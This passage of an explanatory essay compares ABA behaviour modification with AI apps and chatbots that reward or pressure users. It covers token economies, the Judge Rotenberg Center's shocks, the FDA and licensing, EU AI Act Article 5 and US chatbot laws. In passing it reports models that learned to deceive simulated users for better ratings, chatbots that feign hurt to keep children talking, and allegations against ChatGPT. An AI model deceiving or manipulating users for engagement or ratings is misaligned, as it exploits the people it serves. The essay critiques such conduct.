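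A further test, taken from the hidden-influence account, is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alan Strudler's description of manipulation as a chain of events that succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If the woman learned that the app describes her colleagues as bored to keep her practising, she would stop believing the description. The chime would probably still work after someone explained it to her. A guilt trip can also work on someone who understands it, so this test identifies hidden manipulation but not pressure.

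A person may also endorse a change that mainly serves other people. The woman in the first version may want to ask more questions only because her colleagues find quiet people odd. It would be better if the colleagues changed, but she still has to eat lunch with them. An adult who knows what the app does should have the final say. Overruling her for her own good would treat an autistic person's account of herself as though it didn't count, which is what Keyes objected to.

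People sometimes refuse what they earlier endorsed. The woman might tell the app in January to keep reminding her even if she says "not today" in March. The app could reasonably send another reminder the next day. It should not pressure her with a gloomy summary after she refuses, and she should always be able to cancel the instruction.

Checking for harm could also make the boy easier to manipulate. To notice that he is miserable, the app might have to analyse his voice or face, and the same information would help it learn which rewards he finds hardest to resist. A company can reduce this danger by keeping the information out of the reward signal, or by having people ask him how he is, which costs more but also gives him someone to complain to.

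The order of priority should be different for children than for adults. A nine-year-old can say whether he likes the app, and that should count for a lot, but he can't be expected to spot a hidden reward signal or foresee the effects of masking. The adults who chose the app for him therefore need better evidence that the change in his behaviour is good for him, and they have to watch for harm themselves.

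### How far the comparison with ABA holds

Many users of AI systems are adults who can leave, so their endorsement is much better evidence than a parent's guess about a four-year-old, and the first test becomes stronger. Freedom to refuse becomes weaker evidence that a system isn't manipulative, because nearly every app with a delete button offers it. It is more useful to ask what users would lose by leaving. A receptionist may lose a bonus, and someone attached to an AI companion may feel that he is losing a friend. The comparison with ABA is closest for children and for adults whose carers, employers or schools have chosen the software.

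An AI system may also have no stated target behaviour, whereas a behaviour analyst is supposed to define hers before she starts. People can't endorse or reject a target such as "checks the app in bed" if nobody has proposed it. The tests about endorsement and about whom the change serves are then hard to apply, and the question of who gains becomes more important. If a company earns money from the time people spend on its app, an investigator can at least look for habits that increase that time. She still has to work out what users would have done otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's preferences change even without AI, and that "no recommender" could mean a feed in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

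Scale makes the duty to look for harm much stronger. Suppose a method seriously harms one person in every 1,000. A clinic that treats 40 children has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing even one case, so its staff could honestly believe the method is safe. An app with five million users would harm 5,000 of them. Its owner could follow just 3,000 users and have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who was harmed. The owner could also switch off the rewards for a random group for a month and ask whether they were glad. This would make the test of fading rewards far more informative than it is with one child.

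Adapting to each user makes an AI system harder to oversee. Two women using the same coaching app can receive very different summaries, so one woman's approval is little evidence of how the app treats the other. Results for the average user may not show how it treats either of them. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies can create so many personalised versions that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later. A behaviour analyst's supervisor can at least read one child's plan and watch a session.

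The largest difference between ABA and most apps that shape behaviour is disability. Autistic critics of ABA object to its method, and also to adults who treated harmless ways of moving and talking as defects, often with physical force and for many hours a week. An accountant who gets a badge for opening an app isn't being taught that there is something wrong with the kind of person he is. Whether a change serves other people's comfort is therefore a less serious concern for most walking apps than for lessons in "quiet hands", which teach autistic children to keep their hands still. The concern is fully as serious when the user is disabled and the software rewards her for seeming less so, as a coaching app might.

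The comparison can also be unfair to ABA. Some of its defenders have in mind a child who bites through his own skin or can't tell anyone that he is in pain, and very few consumer apps offer anything as valuable as helping that child in return for the control they exercise. A parent may accept weeks of rewards and some tears so that her daughter can ask for help, and a company has no comparable justification for seeking another ten minutes of someone's evening.

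## What do laws and professional codes now require?

American courts began to restrict behaviour modification in the early 1970s, when state hospitals and prisons used it widely. Much of the law from that period concerns what an institution may take away from people to offer back as a reward. Newer rules on AI are mainly about deception and serious harm.

### Earning a bed

Many hospitals ran token economies, in which patients earned tokens for approved behaviour and spent them on things they wanted. In a well-known Illinois programme, tokens bought a choice of bedroom or a walk outside. Some other programmes made patients earn their meals. Staff often gave tokens for chores the hospital needed done, such as mopping floors or washing dishes.

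*Wyatt v. Stickney*, a lawsuit over conditions in Alabama's institutions, made this much harder. In 1972 Judge Frank Johnson set minimum standards that entitled patients to a bed, an adequate diet, visitors, exercise and their own clothes. Hospitals could not make privileges or release depend on work that kept the hospital running, and they had to pay patients who volunteered for such work at least the minimum wage.

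Wexler, a law professor at the University of Arizona, examined the legal problems of token economies in "Token and Taboo" (1973) and "Of Rights and Reinforcers" (1974). The ruling that hospitals had to provide the basics unconditionally made it harder for therapists to find rewards, because a patient who had spent thirty years on a ward might want little except food, cigarettes and a comfortable bed. Staff needed to find out what else each patient liked. This was more work, but patients who refused to take part still received the basics.

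Johnson set stricter limits on inflicting pain. At Partlow, a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities, he classed electric shock as a research technique. Staff could use it only in extraordinary circumstances, to stop self-mutilation that threatened lasting damage, and only after trying other methods. His order applied only to Alabama.

Prisons used similar methods. The federal START programme in Missouri put prisoners it considered disruptive into bare conditions and let them earn back privileges. Prisoners sued, and the Bureau of Prisons closed the programme in 1974. The bureau's director, Norman Carlson, later said that it would have attracted less criticism if it had been called an "experiment in control" instead of "behavior modification". Perlin, who directed mental health advocacy for the state of New Jersey, replied that the name didn't matter and that courts should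 ask what rights the inmates had.

In 1974, the Senate's subcommittee on constitutional rights, chaired by Sam Ervin, published a study of federally supported behaviour modification. According to the abstract from NCJRS (1974), the government's criminal justice library, the subcommittee asked whether research subjects had enough protection and whether the federal government should take part in such programmes at all. Its staff found growing interest in controlling behaviour and little thought about individual freedom. *Genocide of the Mind* (Heath, 1974), published in an activist magazine, reported that the government had by then stopped some of its spending on prison control programmes.

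The National Research Act of 1974 led to ethics review for federally funded research on people, but it did not cover ordinary treatment. It also doesn't generally cover a company that tests rewards on its own customers.

### The Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, is the only institution in the United States known to use electric shocks to treat self-injury and aggression. Matthew Israel, a former student of Skinner's, founded it in 1971 as the Behavior Research Institute. In the early years, staff punished residents with pinches, spanking, ammonia fumes and a helmet that played loud static.

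In 1985 a 22-year-old resident, Vincent Milletich, died after staff restrained him and put the helmet on him. The state tried to close the institute. The institute sued, and Judge Ernest Rotenberg sided with it. A 1987 consent decree let the institute continue if a court approved each resident's treatment. The institute later renamed itself after the judge.

Linda Cornelison, a 19-year-old who could not speak, died in 1990 of a perforated stomach. Staff had mistaken signs of her illness for misbehaviour and punished her dozens of times in her last hours at the institute. State investigators called her treatment "inhumane beyond all reason", though they did not conclude that it had killed her. The Autistic Women and Nonbinary Network (AWN), an advocacy group, blames the center's methods for at least six deaths. Neither Milletich nor Cornelison died from an electric shock.

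The center adopted shock devices around the time of Cornelison's death. When a resident stopped responding to a commercial model, the center built a stronger one, the graduated electronic decelerator. Residents carry the equipment in a backpack, according to Delaware Public Media's *School shocks students with disabilities* (2019), and staff can trigger a two-second shock.

In 2002 staff shocked 18-year-old Andre McCollins 31 times in a day, starting when he refused to take off his coat. Reviewers from New York State, which paid for many residents, reported in 2006 that staff also gave shocks for nagging, swearing and untidiness. In 2007 a caller posing as a supervisor got night staff to give two teenagers more than 100 shocks between them. Court approval of a treatment plan did not prevent any of this, because the judge who approves a plan isn't present when staff give the shocks.

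The case for the center rests on people whom nobody else had managed to help, some of whom had blinded themselves or broken their own bones before they arrived. The center's parents' association calls the shocks a "life saving treatment of last resort" in Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021), and a parent who has watched a child go blind from self-injury has reason to fear losing anything that stops it. Before a case goes to a judge, Massachusetts also requires clinicians to certify that other treatments have failed, and a peer review committee and a human rights committee to approve the shocks.

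But Axios' *Court overturns FDA ban on school's use of electric shock devices* (2021) cites Shain Neumeier, a lawyer who has represented former residents, as saying that many of the residents can't consent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, banned the use of the shock devices to treat self-injury and aggression in March 2020. It accepted that shocks can immediately interrupt a behaviour, but found no good evidence of a lasting benefit. It also linked the devices to burns, depression, post-traumatic stress and learned helplessness, in which a person gives up trying to respond.

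The center and a group of parents and guardians challenged the ban, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court overturned it two to one. Writing for the majority in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, Sentelle (2021) explained that one statute lets the FDA ban a dangerous device, but another forbids it to interfere when a practitioner prescribes a legally marketed device for any condition. Because shock devices remained legal for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking, the FDA could not stop practitioners from using them for self-injury unless it banned them for every use. The court did not decide whether the shocks were safe.

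Congress removed that obstacle in December 2022 by letting the FDA ban a device for particular uses. Earlier that year, it had dropped an outright ban on the shocks from another bill, according to Disability Scoop's *Lawmakers Drop Plan To Ban Electric Shock Devices For Those With IDD*.

FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) renewed the agency's attempt to ban the devices. The agency had found five new studies since its earlier review, but four were by the center's own staff and relied largely on records the agency had already seen. In one study, staff were phasing out shocks by plan for only 23 of 173 people. The agency also thought adverse events had probably been underreported. It argued that treatment had advanced, because clinicians now generally succeed by finding out what triggers the behaviour and teaching alternatives, sometimes with medication.

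The FDA expected to decide by May 2026 but missed that date and then suggested November, according to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*. *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed 187 items awaiting White House review on 4 December. The proposal was not among them, and no final rule appears to be public. The center still gives shocks to 54 of its 347 residents, according to PureSource News. The 1987 decree also remains in force. A Massachusetts judge refused to lift it in 2018 and the state's highest court upheld her decision in 2023, although all the evidence before her dated from 2016 or earlier.

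The Association for Behavior Analysis International took no firm position on electric skin shock until 2022, when its members voted to oppose it "under any condition" and rejected an alternative that would have allowed it in extraordinary cases. The vote made it harder for the center to present shock as accepted practice, but it could not stop the shocks because the association is a membership body and does not license anyone.

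### What a licence covers

Professional regulation of behaviour analysts also grew out of an abuse scandal. In 1972 investigators found that staff at Sunland, a Florida institution for people with intellectual disabilities, had beaten and humiliated residents in the name of behaviour modification. Wexler's *Reflections on the Legal Regulation of Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings* describes the standards that he and other members of a Florida task force drew up for the state's programmes. Florida later began to examine and certify behaviour analysts, and the Behavior Analyst Certification Board, founded in 1998, developed from that scheme. Most US states now license behaviour analysts, usually on the basis of the Board's certificate.

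The Board can suspend or revoke a certificate, require extra supervision and publish these actions. A state licensing board can also stop someone from practising. Both boards deal with individuals, so if a company presses its analysts to recommend 30 hours a week for every child, a parent can complain to them about the analyst who signed the plan but not about the company's policy.

Time limits are another problem. The Board generally wants complaints within six months. That is workable for a parent who has just seen something alarming, but not for an adult of 25 who has come to believe that lessons in hiding his stimming harmed him at five.

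The code leaves much to judgement. It permits punishment when less intrusive methods have failed, or when a treatment team decides that leaving the behaviour alone is more dangerous than punishing it. It doesn't specifically address electric shock, and its requirement to obtain a child's assent is weak. An analyst can therefore follow the code and still do things that the professional association opposes.

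The code was written before chatbots came into wide use and does not mention AI. Its ordinary duties, including confidentiality, competence and responsibility for the treatment plan, still apply to an analyst who uses an AI tool. Adrienne Jennings and David Cox tried to open the discussion among practitioners in *Starting the Conversation Around the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2023). The Board can discipline only certified analysts, so it cannot act against a software company that employs none, even if the company's product gives a child the same lesson an analyst would.

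Some states have started to regulate the service rather than the person providing it. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative work. It defines therapy as treatment of mental or behavioural health, which might include ABA. Products sold as "wellness" or education can more easily avoid such laws. The FDA's powers are similarly limited, since software that teaches a skill can count as a medical device if it is marketed as a treatment for autism, while a game that teaches the same skill without that claim may not.

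### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the product itself. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans concern influence on behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) explain them but are not binding on courts.

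Point (a) has four elements, and a regulator has to establish all of them.

For the ban to apply, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Despite the word "purposefully", the guidelines say that the ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation, and that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's feedback. The models that learned to deceive simulated users for better ratings show how this could happen.

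The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, which means more than a slight nudge. Because the effect alone is enough, a company can't defend itself by showing that it meant well.

The distortion must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. A chatbot that hides the cost of a subscription meets both conditions much more clearly than one that offers a badge.

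Finally, the influence must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. Small harms can also add up over time, as they might with an app that someone uses every day.

Point (b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, and so distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require any particular technique or mention informed decisions, so an openly offered reward can break the law if it is offered to a child.

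The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and then uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, which is a textbook use of operant conditioning. Another example is a toy that gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Although the children know they are getting rewards, the Commission considers both products prohibited because they exploit children's limited self-control or judgement.

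Later amendments have not changed these two points. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, and legislators later added a ban aimed at sexual images made without consent. National authorities enforce Article 5, but many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. Some European action on companion apps has relied on older law. For example, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025 for breaches of data protection law, including the lack of effective age checks.

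### A reward app for an autistic boy

Suppose a company in the EU sells an app for autistic six-year-olds. The tablet's camera checks whether a boy is looking at a face on the screen and keeping his hands still. When he does both, a cartoon train moves along a track, and the app learns which trains work best for him. His mother understands this and has agreed to it. In a later version, without telling her, the company changes the app's reward signal to minutes of use. The trains now come at unpredictable moments, and he starts to play late into the night.

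| Element | Original app | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, point (a) | Probably absent: the rewards are open and the mother knows the target | Arguable: the purpose of the rewards has changed and nobody has told her |
| Impaired decision, point (a) | Hard to show | Easier to show for the mother, who is deciding on false assumptions |
| Vulnerability, point (b) | He is a young child and disabled, but "exploits" is disputable | The app uses his limited self-control to keep him playing |
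| Material distortion, both points | Yes, if the app works: it is built to change how he moves and looks | Yes, if he plays far more than he otherwise would |
| Significant harm, both points | Disputed | Likely if he loses a lot of sleep for months |

The original app is probably lawful, though autistic critics would say that it exploits a boy's love of trains to teach him masking. A regulator would need to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, and research on masking has not established how much harm such lessons cause. The Act's preamble also says the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, that meets medical standards and has the consent of the patient or a legal representative. If the app qualifies as treatment, the mother's consent helps the company, even if her son keeps turning away from the screen.

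The later version is much closer to the Commission's example of the compulsive game, and point (b) would be the better ground for a case. The regulator would still need the company's records to find out that the reward signal had changed, and it would need evidence that the app, rather than something else, was keeping him awake.

The law is more likely to stop an app that keeps a boy awake than one that trains him to hide being autistic, although the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) would object strongly to both. Lost sleep is easy to recognise as harm, but the two sides of the ABA dispute have argued for decades about whether training an autistic child to keep his hands still is a harm or an achievement.

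### Chatbot laws in the United States

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first American laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referral to a crisis service. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. People injured when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

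An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, essentially a variable schedule of reinforcement. It would also have restricted encouragement to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed these provisions before the bill passed, so a chatbot that reminds a child to take a break may still reward the child for staying.

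On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it could amount to a total ban for minors. Like SB 243, New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a response to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

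Some later state laws deal with reinforcement more directly. Washington's 2026 law prohibits manipulative engagement techniques with minors, such as a chatbot pretending to be lonely or hurt when a child wants to leave. An Oregon law passed the same year restricts unpredictable rewards meant to keep minors engaged. Both take effect in January 2027, so it's too early to know how companies will respond. They also protect only minors, though De Freitas and colleagues found that emotional farewells could keep adults in a conversation too.

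Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

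No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the states win because OpenAI misdescribed its product, a company could reduce its legal risk by describing the same product more honestly. Parents would then have better information, but the chatbot's behaviour might not change.

### Do the rules miss open reinforcement?

Critics argue that rules like these cover lies and tricks but not reinforcement that is done openly. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made a related criticism of the AI Act's first draft in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), pointing out that harm from manipulation can build up gradually, without any single event serious enough to break the law. For example, a user who gets a badge every evening may stop seeing her friends over a year, even though she never received a false message and no single badge caused the change.

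A second version of the criticism comes from ABA, where telling parents the truth does little for the child whose behaviour is being changed. A therapist who teaches a child "quiet hands" usually tells the parents what she is doing and why. Deception law doesn't cover her, and it wouldn't cover an app that did the same thing openly.

Defenders of the rules have a good case on the text of the AI Act. The final version covers effects as well as intentions, recognises harm that accumulates, and in point (b) protects children and disabled people whether or not there is deception. Other European law covers some of what the Act leaves out. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the Digital Services Act, without having to show that users were unaware the videos would keep playing.

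They can also reply that a general ban on open reinforcement would be absurd, because it would prohibit sticker charts, loyalty cards and the vouchers that help people stop using cocaine. Legislators need another criterion to distinguish these from the compulsive game, and serious harm is the obvious candidate because courts know how to hear evidence about it.

That reply is convincing about loyalty cards but weaker about children's products, because proving harm depends on someone having looked for it, and the companies that hold the records mostly have no duty to look. The FDA at least had decades of case files from a single building. In *Wyatt v. Stickney*, Johnson avoided the problem by listing things that no programme could make patients earn, such as a bed, so patients didn't have to prove that earning them had caused injury. Chatbot laws contain very few such rules, but a legislature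 could write a similar list for children's software without settling what counts as manipulation. It might, for example, bar apps from making a child earn the right to stop or to reach a parent.
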